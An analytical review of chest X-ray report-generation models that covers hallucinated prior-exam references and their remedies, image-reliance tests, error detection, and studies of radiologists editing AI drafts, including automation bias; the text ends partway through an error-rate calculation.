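Radiologists' reports include much that can't be seen in the image. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists comparisons with earlier exams, past procedures, the view, recommendations, and messages to other doctors, such as a note that the radiologist phoned a colleague at 4 p.m. By the paper's keyword count, 52.6% of the MIMIC-CXR training reports mention an earlier study and 10.5% make a recommendation. The training loss rewards a model for predicting these phrases even when it lacks the information behind them.

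References to earlier exams that a model has not seen are easy to count, because software can search for the words that signal them. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found such references in 43.0% of its model's reports. A radiologist has to check each one, and some also omit information. For example, "Cardiac size is unchanged" leaves open whether the heart is enlarged.

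The oldest remedy for invented references to earlier exams is to clean the training text, as *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022) did. The 2023 study deleted every training sentence that cited an earlier exam and retrained the model. Invented references fell by 99.8%, but agreement on disease labels fell by 4.0%, presumably because the deleted sentences also described disease. Rewriting such sentences keeps more of that information. Nguyen and colleagues gave a language model rules that turn "New large right pneumothorax" into "Large right pneumothorax" and "Resolved opacities" into "No opacities", but 30.5% of the reports still mentioned an earlier study after this cleaning.

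Preference training can correct a finished model. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, took 19,806 MIMIC-CXR reports likely to mention an earlier exam and had GPT-4 rewrite them without the comparisons. They then trained the model to prefer each rewritten report to its original. Most lines in the two versions are identical, so penalizing the whole original would also penalize correct statements. The team therefore tried giving the other lines less weight when calculating a report's log-probability:

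> weighted log p(report) = Σ weight(line) × log p(line)

Lines about an earlier exam have a weight of 1 and all other lines have a weight of γ, so all lines count equally when γ = 1, and only lines about earlier exams count when γ = 0. The trained models wrote 3.2 to 4.8 times fewer lines that cited an unseen exam, and their clinical accuracy scores stayed about the same. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references to earlier exams from the training reports, so the method works even with imperfect examples.

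The opposite remedy is to give the model the earlier exam. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained two versions of the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma. One received a single image, and the other received all the context available for each patient, including other views, the Indication and up to two earlier exams. Some patients had no earlier exam, so the second version could learn to write about change only when it had an earlier exam for comparison. The team then tested both versions without any context and searched their reports for 33 words and phrases such as "new", "stable" and "worsened".

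| Remedy | Invented comparisons before | After | Effect on findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentences from training reports | 43.0% of reports | About 0.1% | Label agreement 4.0% lower |
| Preference training | Not cleaned | 3.2 to 4.8 times fewer lines | About the same |
| Train with earlier exams (Findings) | 22.9% of reports | 10.7% | Label agreement about the same |
| Train with earlier exams (Impression) | 43.8% of reports | 25.8% | Label agreement slightly lower |

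Deletion works best by this count. Training with earlier exams leaves many invented comparisons, though probably fewer than the table suggests, because the word list includes "increased" and "developing", which radiologists sometimes use without referring to an earlier image. For follow-up exams, only training with earlier exams gives the model the information it needs to say whether a patient is getting better.

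A system built to compare exams still needs a second input when a patient has only one exam. In *CPVB-RG*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a second copy of the current image, which they treat as a refinement of that image and not as evidence of change. But a patient in stable condition would also produce two nearly identical images, so a system like this should be checked with the kind of word count that Kang and colleagues ran.

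Developers can also add context from other patients by retrieving the reports of similar-looking X-rays and putting them in the prompt. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, tested this on 100 MIMIC-CXR studies with LLaVA-1.5, an older general-purpose model, and found that the retrieved reports introduced errors. For 24 of 28 normal X-rays, the search returned at least one abnormal report, because the similarity score depended mostly on anatomy and how the image was taken. To estimate how much generated and retrieved reports would overlap by chance, the team compared reports written from the image alone with retrieved reports that the model had never received. The overlap rate was 0.18, and the rates with retrieval were four to five times as high.

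Models invent measurements for another reason. Software resizes every image before it reaches the encoder, so the model usually has no scale, yet its training reports are full of distances in centimeters. *FactCheXcker* (Heiman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) corrected the measurements in reports by 11 models, including MedVersa and MAIRA-2. A language model turns each measurement in the draft into a query and writes code that calls specialized image tools, which measure the distance using the pixel size stored with the original image. The system then replaces the number in the draft, or deletes the phrase if the tools find no such object. The correction improved 10 of the 11 models. The reported average improvement of 135% is hard to interpret, since an error cannot shrink by more than 100%.

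### Writing without looking

A fluent, plausible report may depend little on the patient's X-ray. Liu and colleagues, who developed the specialist model CheXLoc, tested this in November 2026 by replacing the images in 2,347 MIMIC-CXR studies with blank ones. CheXLoc's 1/RadCliQ-v1 score fell by 0.434, and the other models' scores fell by between 0.019 and 0.235. The reports from the model with the smallest drop matched the references almost as well without the X-ray as with it.

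A small drop in score when blank images replace the real ones can mean that the model ignores the images, but it can also mean that its reports were already poor. The metric also rewards style. CheXLoc scored 1.226 with the real images and about 0.79 with blank ones, which is still higher than MAIRA-2's 0.694 with the real images. CheXLoc was trained only on reports from Boston, and much of its score evidently comes from matching their style.

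In the examples Liu and colleagues published, MAIRA-2, MedGemma, CheXagent and CheXLoc reported no abnormalities for the blank image. The team considers this reasonable, although ideally a model would ask for a valid X-ray. In a hospital, a failed image transfer could therefore produce a normal report. MedVersa instead reported abnormalities. This result may be unfair to MedVersa, because Liu and colleagues may not have run it as its makers intended. They measured a BLEU-2 of 0.000 and a 1/RadCliQ-v1 of 0.505 for it on IU X-ray, whereas Microsoft's team measured a 1/RadCliQ-v1 of 1.48.

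Removing only the diseased part of the image makes a finer test. Liu and colleagues used X-rays with boxes around the findings and gave each model two altered versions, one showing only the boxed area and one with that area removed. The report on the boxed area should mention the finding and nothing else (sufficiency). The report on the rest should drop that finding and keep the others (necessity). The average of the two is a score from 0 to 1:

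> LAGE = (sufficiency + necessity) / 2

No model reached 0.4 on any of the four findings. CheXLoc scored highest on pneumothorax, at 0.377, while most other models scored below 0.2. MAIRA-2 scored highest on effusion, opacity and edema, at about 0.32 to 0.40. In one case, MAIRA-2 still reported a pneumothorax after researchers had removed it from the image. The scores probably understate the models' performance somewhat, because removing the box around a large finding can also remove other abnormalities.

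Researchers can also swap one patient's image for another's. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) did this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about MIMIC-CXR exams, replacing each X-ray with one for which the opposite answer was correct. A system that relied on the image would change all of its correct answers, but four systems kept about half of theirs, and another answered yes whatever the image. A medical language model that received only the question scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that could use the X-ray. These results may not fully apply to report writing, because a request for a report doesn't name a finding for the model to guess about.

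A model that makes little use of the image also tends to write the same text for many patients. The best measurements come from CT. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates* (2026), the most common radiologist's report appeared 13 times in 1,564 cases, or 0.8%. The texts that two of the models repeated most often each described an entirely normal chest, and both models scored close to zero on the paper's measure for rare findings. Corbière and colleagues found that most CT models made more significant errors than a template report describing a normal chest, while the best specialist chest X-ray models did not. Chest X-ray models face similar but milder pressure toward normal reports. Nguyen and colleagues found no abnormality in 41.3% of the MIMIC-CXR training reports but in only 19.8% of the test reports, so "normal" is a safer guess in training than in the test.

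### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding tries to correct this habit while the model writes, without further training. The software calculates the probability of each possible next word twice, once with the X-ray and once with the X-ray masked or distorted. It then favors words that the X-ray made more likely:

> score(word) = log p(word | image) + α × [log p(word | image) − log p(word | masked image)]

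Suppose the next word, before "pleural effusion", is either "no" or "small". The model gives "no" 60% and "small" 40% with the image, and 90% and 10% with the image masked. Ordinary decoding would choose "no". With α = 1, the adjusted scores correspond to 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4 for "no" and 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 for "small", so the report mentions the effusion. The image made "small" four times as likely, and the adjustment lets that increase outweigh the model's tendency to write "no". A harmless shadow that resembles fluid would raise the score in the same way, so the method can add false-positive findings as well as recover missed ones.

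*CWCD* (2026) applies contrastive decoding to chest X-rays by masking the image and writing the Findings one body region at a time. One reason is that models, including CheXagent-2, pay less attention to the image as the report gets longer. *CCD* (2025) instead steers the wording with the predictions of a separate disease classifier. For Harrison.Rad 1.5, Mall and colleagues use an in-house method inspired by contrastive decoding. *SelfCue* (2026), a study of CT reports, contrasts the model's output with and without a prompt. It found that a model's internal activations can contain correct information that its report gets wrong, and that the contrast recovers some of that information.

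*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributes such gains in free-form text from general-purpose models entirely to a filter that usually accompanies contrastive decoding, rather than to the contrast itself. The filter discards every word the model scores as unlikely given the image, so the model comes close to always choosing the most likely word. Tests of contrastive decoding on X-ray reports should therefore include a comparison with a model that always chooses the most likely word. Many developers already run their models that way, and for them the method may add nothing.

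### Children, poor images and patient groups

*Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that children make up less than 1% of MIMIC-CXR. Children's hearts and lungs have different proportions from an adult's, and children move, so their images are often rotated or blurred. The team tried the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma on children's X-rays at an African health-AI event. The model had scored 84% on a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, where the best of three radiology residents scored 77%. Yet it described the heart of an infant with a large pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) as normal in size, although the outline was plainly enlarged and rounded.

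Image quality affected MedGemma's output in another case. It identified a foreign body in a child's esophagus on an upright frontal view, but missed the same object on a rotated view taken with the child lying down, and added diagnoses that the image did not support. In a child with confirmed tuberculosis, it reported only an opacity in the left upper lobe. These single cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. *Quantitative Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs in Pediatric Radiology Report Generation* (Ding and Cao, 2025) tested multimodal language models on chest X-rays of children with pneumonia and also concluded that models need training data from children.

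The best evidence on prompts is more about their content than their phrasing. Nguyen and colleagues studied MIMIC-CXR reports that did not find a pneumothorax. When the Indication mentioned pneumothorax, 42.7% of these reports explicitly ruled it out, compared with 9.1% when it did not. A model trained on these reports will probably add or drop "no pneumothorax" depending on the Indication, even when the image is the same. Extra context helps little if the model did not have it in training. When Kang and colleagues gave earlier exams and other context to the MedGemma version trained on single images, its agreement on findings rose by less than one point. With context in both training and testing, agreement rose from 40.2 to 43.4.

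Liu and colleagues at Microsoft compared reports by their UniRG-CXR model across patient groups, using 1/RadCliQ-v1, where higher is better.

| Comparison | Scores |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.01 and 1.02 |
| Under 60, and 60 or over | 0.99 and 1.03 |
| White and non-White patients | 1.06 and 0.96 |
| White and non-White women | 1.13 and 0.92 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but that does not show that the groups are equal. The team's conclusion that the model performs equitably is therefore firmer than the data support. The last gap corresponds to roughly 23% more predicted errors for non-White women. The metric is also sensitive to wording, so a gap could come from how radiologists wrote the reference reports. The same caution applies to the similar result for MAIRA-X.

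### Rare findings and misplaced tubes

An average gives every report the same weight, so a failure confined to a few very sick patients barely changes it. In the MIMIC-CXR test set that Heiman and colleagues used, 182 of 2,288 reports mention an endotracheal tube, the breathing tube that connects a patient to a ventilator. A model that made one error about the tube in each of these reports would add 0.08 to its average number of errors per report. The best model in the RadMatch audit averaged 2.08. A misplaced breathing tube can deprive a patient of oxygen or collapse a lung, but missing every such case would change the average even less. If 7.7% of these tubes were in the wrong place, the share that the MAIRA-X team found for devices in Mayo Clinic reports, missing all 14 would add 0.006.

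Some tests score dangerous findings separately. RadMatch calculates the share of critical and urgent findings that a model reports correctly, and counts any hedge about a critical finding as an error. Other tests use only one kind of finding. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a test of six models on 247 chest X-rays for lung nodules, which can be early cancers. The best model, LLaVA-Rad, found 27% of the nodules, and a model trained on CheXpert Plus found one in 154. Radiologists in a Seoul emergency department reported only 21% of the nodules and masses visible on CT, so part of the difficulty comes from the X-ray being a flat image.

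Heiman and colleagues built a check for breathing tubes. The tip should be 3 to 7 cm above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides, and their software marks any other distance as incorrect. They used a fixed rule because GPT-4o mini, which handled the text, could not reliably tell whether a number was above or below a limit. The tool that locates the tip and the carina is off by 0.94 cm on average and by 12 cm at worst, so a tube at 2.5 cm, which is too low, could measure 3.4 cm and pass. The tool that decides whether a tube is present recognizes 99% of them, but only 57% of the images it flags have a tube according to the radiologist's report. The check would therefore miss some tubes that a report invents. The experiment covers only models from 2024 and earlier, so it does not include MAIRA-X, which was specially trained on devices.

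### Catching errors before a radiologist reads the draft

A draft would be easier to check if each statement came with a reliable confidence estimate. An estimate is well calibrated if statements with 90% confidence turn out to be right 90% of the time. Researchers usually sort the statements into groups of similar confidence and average the gaps:

> calibration error = Σ (share of statements in group) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

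To help radiologists find errors, a model's confidence must be lower for wrong statements than for right ones, and good calibration does not guarantee this. In the earlier example, 100 X-rays look the same to the encoder, but four show a faint pneumothorax. A model that wrote "no pneumothorax" with 96% confidence every time would have a calibration error of zero, yet a radiologist could not tell from the confidence which four drafts were wrong.

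One way to estimate a model's confidence is to have it write several reports on the same image and measure how much they agree. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) samples ten. The system can then withhold the least consistent reports, and the paper tests whether this reduces invented references to earlier exams, using a list of 43 phrases. This approach can miss errors that a model makes every time. When trained without earlier exams, MAIRA-2 still mentioned a comparison in about three-quarters of its reports, so most of its samples would agree with each other despite being wrong.

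*ReXTrust* (2024) instead trains a detector on the internal states of the report-writing model, MedVersa. ReXTrust splits the report into single claims and judges each one. For example, a sentence ruling out pneumonia, pneumothorax and effusion becomes three claims. The method needs access to the model's weights, so it cannot be used on closed commercial models unless their maker builds the detector.

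A separate model can also check the report against the image. *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes et al., 2025) describes one that assesses whether a finding is real and whether the report gives its correct location. On reports by several current models, its scores had a concordance of 0.997 with scores based on the known correct findings, where 1 is perfect agreement. That figure does not show what share of individual errors the checker misses.

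Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) give error rates for their checker, RAD-LINTER, in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*. An image classifier scores the X-ray for nine diseases, and a small language model (1.5 billion parameters, trained on 1,816 examples) compares the scores with the report. The scores and report conflict when the report omits, denies or hedges a finding that scored high, or affirms one that scored low.

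Cheng and colleagues designed a test that requires a checker to use both the report and the scores. They combined two real reports, one that affirms a finding and one that does not, with two sets of scores from other patients, one high and one low for that finding, to make two consistent and two inconsistent pairs. Each report and each set of scores appears in one consistent and one inconsistent pair, so a checker that used only the report or only the scores would be right half the time. The team compared RAD-LINTER with a program that looks for keywords and nearby words such as "no" and "possible".

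| Result | RAD-LINTER | Keyword program |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs flagged | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| Consistent pairs wrongly flagged | 0.6% | 24.4% |
| All pairs judged correctly | 98.5% | 80.5% |
| Same, on a test with more ambiguous reports | 93.4% | 75.3% |

The two performed about equally when a report left out or denied a high-scoring finding. The language model's advantage came from hedged and affirmed findings, where the wording is harder to interpret. Without its special training, the language model was right 52.7% of the time, little better than chance.

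These rates measure only how well RAD-LINTER compares a report with a classifier's scores, and the scores may be wrong. If the classifier gave a high effusion score to 5 of 100 patients who had no fluid, RAD-LINTER would flag about five correct reports, and the test would count each flag as correct. If the classifier and the report-writing model missed the same faint finding, comparing the draft with the scores would not reveal the error. The test also left out scores in the middle range, where a classifier is least certain. Automatic labelers, not radiologists, supplied the correct answers, and about three-quarters of the groups of four concern an enlarged heart or partial lung collapse. None concerns pneumothorax, and the nine diseases do not cover misplaced tubes. Cheng and colleagues propose that radiologists next judge the flags on X-rays, each paired with its own report.

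## Radiologists working from AI drafts

The treating doctor acts on the report that a radiologist signs, not on the AI's draft. The radiologist can correct a poor draft before it does harm, but even a good draft can lead to a worse report if the radiologist stops looking carefully at the X-ray. Researchers therefore compare signed reports produced with and without drafts, and how long they took.

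In a reader study, radiologists report archived X-rays under test conditions, often reading the same ones twice. Researchers can check every report against an agreed answer, and no patient depends on the result. In a live study, radiologists sign reports on current patients during normal work. Each X-ray usually gets only one report, so researchers can't tell what the same radiologist would have written without the draft.

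### Reader studies

Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues tested drafts from AIRead, the specialist model that did better than the radiologists in the Seoul emergency department, in a reader study published in the journal *Radiology* in March 2025. According to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, five radiologists first reported 758 chest X-rays from the public PadChest dataset without AI, and in a second session they started from AIRead's drafts. Two thoracic radiologists rated the reports from both sessions. The median scores were the same with and without drafts, at 5 out of 5 for agreement and 4.5 for quality, but scores overall were higher with drafts by a statistically significant margin.

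The table combines the reading times with accuracy figures from Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*. The researchers measured accuracy on a subset of 258 X-rays.

| Measure | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading time | 34.2 s | 19.8 s |
| Sensitivity, lung opacity | 28.8% | 51.3% |
| Sensitivity, consolidation | 56.8% | 74.7% |
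| Sensitivity, pleural lesions | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Sensitivity, widened mediastinum | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| Sensitivity, lung nodules | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Sensitivity, lowest to highest reader | 54.2% to 80.7% | 71.1% to 80.8% |
| Specificity, lowest to highest reader | 84.9% to 93.4% | 85.2% to 87.3% |

The five readers performed more alike when they worked from the drafts. The least sensitive reader gained at least 17 points, while the highest sensitivity among the readers hardly changed. But the reader with the highest specificity lost at least six points, which means at least six more false alarms per 100 normal cases. Sensitivity improved for all findings except nodules.

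One X-ray from the study shows how a draft can change a diagnosis. Without AI, three of the five radiologists reported a nodule. AIRead's draft described scattered calcified granulomas, which are usually harmless. With the draft, four radiologists reported granulomatous calcifications and only one still reported a nodule.

One radiologist, who distrusted the drafts throughout the study, became slower when using them. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* notes that the study's corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the model's developer.

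Because the session with drafts came second, some of the time saved may be due to practice. In a later study by Hong's group, described in Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, five radiologists read 756 X-rays with drafts from another model, KARA-CXR. Their average time fell by 6.5 seconds, from 25.8 at the start to 19.3 at the end, with no change in the AI. If practice saved as much in the AIRead study, it would explain a little under half of the 14.4-second difference.

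Over the same period, the share of drafts that the radiologists approved without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They may have become better at recognizing good drafts, or less careful. Even for abnormal X-rays, where report-writing models make most of their errors, they approved 52.6% of the drafts unchanged.

### Separating the AI from the template

An AI draft supplies findings and also changes how a radiologist enters a report, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*. Eight residents and medical students in Aachen, Germany, reported 35 intensive care X-rays in three ways, with at least two weeks between sessions. They wrote free text, filled in an empty template that listed findings by severity, or corrected the same template after an AI had filled it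 in. The AI was an image classifier, not a model that writes text. Cohen's κ measured their agreement with six expert radiologists, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Time per X-ray | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 88 s | 0.58 |
| Empty template | 37 s | 0.60 |
| Template filled in by AI | 25 s | 0.71 |
| AI alone | – | 0.81 |

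The empty template accounts for 51 of the 63 seconds saved. Comparing AI drafts only with free text would have made the full 63 seconds appear to come from the AI. The four more experienced readers were not significantly faster with the AI-filled template than with the empty one.

In the last row, the readers agreed with the experts less than the unedited AI did, so some of their edits must have replaced right answers with wrong ones. Six of the eight reported low trust in the AI, according to EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting*. However, the AI had the unusual advantage of having been trained on X-rays from the same unit, and none of the readers was a board-certified radiologist.

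Khoobi and colleagues also tracked readers' eye movements. Readers averaged 205 quick eye movements over the X-ray when writing free text, compared with 97 when the AI had filled in the template. Fewer movements can mean a more efficient search or a less complete one. Accuracy rose in this study, but most of the findings were mild and all were on the template's list, which made the test easier than if some findings had been outside the list.

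*Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026) tested a model called RaDialog, which suggested the next few words as the radiologist typed instead of drafting the whole report in advance. The radiologist could accept a suggestion with one key or keep typing. Three radiologists in Munich each reported 50 MIMIC-CXR exams with and without the tool.

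| Radiologist | Suggestions accepted | Change in writing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 27% faster |
| 2 | 66% | 11% faster |
| 3 | 41% | 9% slower |

The first radiologist's change was statistically significant, but the other two radiologists' changes and the average time saving of 7.8% were not. All three rated the tool 4 or 5 out of 5 for writing speed, including the one who was slower with it, so radiologists' impressions are a poor substitute for timing them.

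Pellegrini and colleagues also report an 18% time saving on more complex reports, which they identified by how long each had taken without AI. This figure is probably too high. Some reports took long because of an interruption or a moment of indecision, and those would tend to go faster on another attempt with or without AI. Reports that had been quick without AI took 13% longer with it, which is consistent with this explanation, although the change was not significant.

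Hong, the radiologist behind the AIRead study, told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that revising a draft can be at least as much work as writing the report from scratch. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, Hong therefore treats the share of drafts that need no edits as the key to saving time.

### Assistants that answer questions

A radiologist who doubts a statement in a draft could ask an AI assistant about the image. Banerjee, Bijnens and colleagues (2025), in *The Intention-Execution Disconnect in Medical AI*, tested how useful such answers are. They prepared 100 requests about MIMIC-CXR exams, such as listing every tube and checking for complications, and a radiologist selected and edited each one. They gave the requests to OpenAI's o3 and the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, and a radiologist scored the answers from 1 to 5.

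Only 10% of o3's answers and 5% of MedGemma's received full marks for content, and MedGemma produced no answer to 19 requests. Both models usually planned a sensible approach (average scores of 4.2 for o3 and 3.9 for MedGemma) but often misread the X-ray (2.9 and 3.3). o3 also confused left and right. Both models' language scored above 4 on average, so an assistant's wrong answers would read about as well as its right ones. OpenAI has since replaced o3, and newer models may read the images better.

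### Live use at Northwestern

Northwestern University researchers put a drafting model into daily use across a 12-hospital system. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes the first five months, from November 2023 to April 2024. The model is small, with 211 million parameters, and was trained on Northwestern's own reports on X-rays of all parts of the body. It receives the current images, one earlier exam, the reason for the exam and the name of the radiologist. The draft appears in the usual reporting software within seconds, and the radiologist can edit or ignore it.

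The researchers compared 11,980 reports that started from a draft, 82% of them on chest X-rays, with the same number that the same radiologists had written just before they began using the model. They left out exams for which a trainee had prepared a report. Average reporting time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, or 15.5%. Given the margin of error, the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. The researchers estimated that work that would have taken 79 shifts took 67. Reporting times did not change over the period for radiologists who did not use the model, so a general speed-up at the hospitals is an unlikely explanation.

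The radiologists did edit the drafts. For a typical chest X-ray, they changed, added or deleted 31 words for every 100 in the draft.

To check quality, other radiologists reviewed 400 of the chest reports and 400 reports on other parts of the body. Half of each group had started from a draft, and the reviewers did not know which. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or wording. Radiologists later added a correction or other addendum to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without.

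These checks could rule out a large loss of quality but not a small one. If drafts had doubled the share of chest reports with a critical error from 3% to 6%, the reviewers would have seen about 12 such reports among 200 instead of 6, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Addenda are an even less sensitive measure because most errors probably never lead to one. Only 0.13% of reports had an addendum, whereas raters at the Mayo Clinic found a critical error in 3.0% of their ratings of original reports.

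### Flagging urgent findings

The Northwestern team also used the drafts to look for urgent cases. Software searched each new draft for a pneumothorax that the patient's doctors probably did not expect, excluding cases such as patients with recent chest surgery. It ran for 11 weeks on 97,651 X-rays without showing its alerts to anyone.

The software flagged 78 X-rays, and the radiologist's final report confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them. According to the final reports, 33 X-rays showed an unexpected pneumothorax that led the radiologist to contact the patient's doctors, and the software had flagged 24 of these (73%). A flag was ready a median of 24 seconds after the exam, while radiologists notified the doctors after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, a patient with a large pneumothorax went home after a preliminary reading missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours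 later.

In eight of the nine misses, the radiologist described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the model's report ruled out a significant one. A radiologist editing such a draft would start from a statement that the finding was absent, in the cases where it is hardest to see.

### Later studies

Northwestern researchers later studied drafts for CT scans. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* reports that reporting time fell by nearly a quarter in a comparison of 52,230 CT exams, again with the same radiologists' earlier work as the baseline.

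Aidoc released the newest results on 30 November 2026 for First Read, its investigational system for drafting reports. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a peer review of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases in which independent subspecialists did not know which reports had involved First Read. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that radiologists made significantly fewer major errors when they used the drafts. A review of this size can detect differences that Northwestern's could not. However, Aidoc is evaluating its own product, and an overall drop in errors across CT scans and chest X-rays may not hold for chest X-rays alone.

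The wider literature is weak. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies published up to May 2026, 36 of them on chest X-rays. It rated none as having a low risk of bias and found the results too different to combine. The effects on workload were mixed. In a study of brain MRI, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but drafting the Impression increased the time spent on editing.

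### Problems with before-and-after comparisons

Many of these studies compare a period without AI to a later period with it, so other changes between the two can look like effects of the AI. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation* (2026), a Singapore hospital study, has several such differences between its two periods. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays during normal work. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays again with a classifier that suggested findings for a template. The median time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds.

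The radiologists had seen every X-ray four weeks earlier, though they may have forgotten most of them. By the second session, the patients already had their reports, so the radiologists probably had less reason to phone a doctor or look up a patient's history. The hospital's image system timed the first session, apparently in whole minutes, and the AI platform timed the second. The platform also put the X-rays in a new order and introduced the template along with the AI. The Aachen results suggest that a template alone can account for most of the time saved. The study did not measure accuracy.

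Northwestern's design avoids some of these problems because no X-ray appears twice and a control group accounts for changes that affected the whole hospital, but it is more open to self-selection. The analysis included only radiologists who had used the drafts for at least 10 exams, which excluded anyone who tried the model a few times and gave up. Radiologists could also choose whether to use each draft. If they ignored the bad ones, the study would compare exams with the model's better drafts to ordinary exams of all kinds.

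Random assignment would remove most of these objections. Software could decide at random whether the radiologist sees a draft for each X-ray, so that practice, season, workload and type of patient would affect both groups equally. Huang and colleagues at Northwestern acknowledge that their study was not randomized, and suggest comparing reports from two radiologists who read the same X-ray, one editing an AI draft and the other writing independently.

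### Whether editing catches the errors

Senior radiologists already correct reports drafted by trainees, which is one argument for relying on them to edit AI drafts. Models and radiologists also tend to make different mistakes, so the radiologist can remove the model's errors, and the draft can include findings the radiologist would have missed. The gains in sensitivity in the AIRead study support the point about missed findings.

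The argument against AI drafts is that they give a conclusion before the radiologist has searched the image. This could lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Drafts are harmless if they only save typing, but they become risky if radiologists examine the image less as a result. The risk is probably greatest for findings the draft omits, because radiologists would discover them only by searching the whole image.

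Some of the timing data suggest that AI drafts save time by reducing how long radiologists spend looking at the images. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI assistance shortened reading from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when the AI found nothing, and made no difference when there were findings. In Singapore, the median time for X-rays that the AI had classed as normal fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. The radiologists there removed at least one of the AI's suggestions in 46.7% of cases but added a finding in only 3.1%. The AI may have missed very little, or the radiologists may have stopped searching beyond its list. At Northwestern, by contrast, the drafts saved time across a wide range of abnormalities.

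Experiments with deliberate errors measure the bias directly. The clearest is a mammography study described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

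| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures may overstate the danger for chest X-rays. Choosing a category on a scale involves more judgment than deciding whether a large effusion is present, so a suggestion can sway the reader more easily.

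The bias also occurs with advice written by people. Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave readers human-written advice and labeled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice made the readers significantly less accurate whichever label it carried.

The harm was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where participants interpreted X-rays before they saw the AI's decision and could then change their minds. Correct AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Committing to an answer first may protect readers, though the participants and tasks differ too much from those in the mammography study to be sure. With a draft report, by contrast, the AI's text is already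 there when the radiologist opens the exam.

Only one of these experiments, reported in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), planted errors in draft reports. GPT-4 prepared drafts for 20 chest CT scans and added one to three errors to half of them. One board-certified radiologist and two residents edited either a draft, with its abnormal findings highlighted, or a standard normal template. The median time was 435 seconds with drafts and 573 seconds with the template. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts and 0.38 with the template.

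That is about 8 errors in 30 reports against 11 in 29, too few to show a difference. But the 30 reports must have contained at least 15 or so planted errors, so if most of those were clinically significant, the readers removed roughly half or more. The researchers highlighted abnormal findings, real or not, which would draw attention to an invented finding but not to an omission. Four of the seven researchers work part-time for a company that develops AI for radiology.

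None of this tests the worry specific to generated reports, that fluent, confident prose makes people trust a draft more than they should. *Augmentation or erosion* calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Errors per 1,000 reports

A simple calculation shows how these quantities combine. Suppose that D of every 1,000 drafts contain a critical error. The radiologist catches a share c of these errors, and also spoils a share s of the good drafts by introducing a critical error, as the readers in Aachen sometimes did when they overruled a correct AI. Then:

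> signed reports with a critical error = D × (1 − c) + (1,000 − D) × s

The Mayo Clinic study found critical errors in 4.6% of MAIRA-X's reports and 3.0% of the originals, so D is 46 per 1,000 reports and the comparison without drafts is 30. The catch rates in the table come from the mammography results for wrong suggestions, plus an assumed careful reader who catches 80%.

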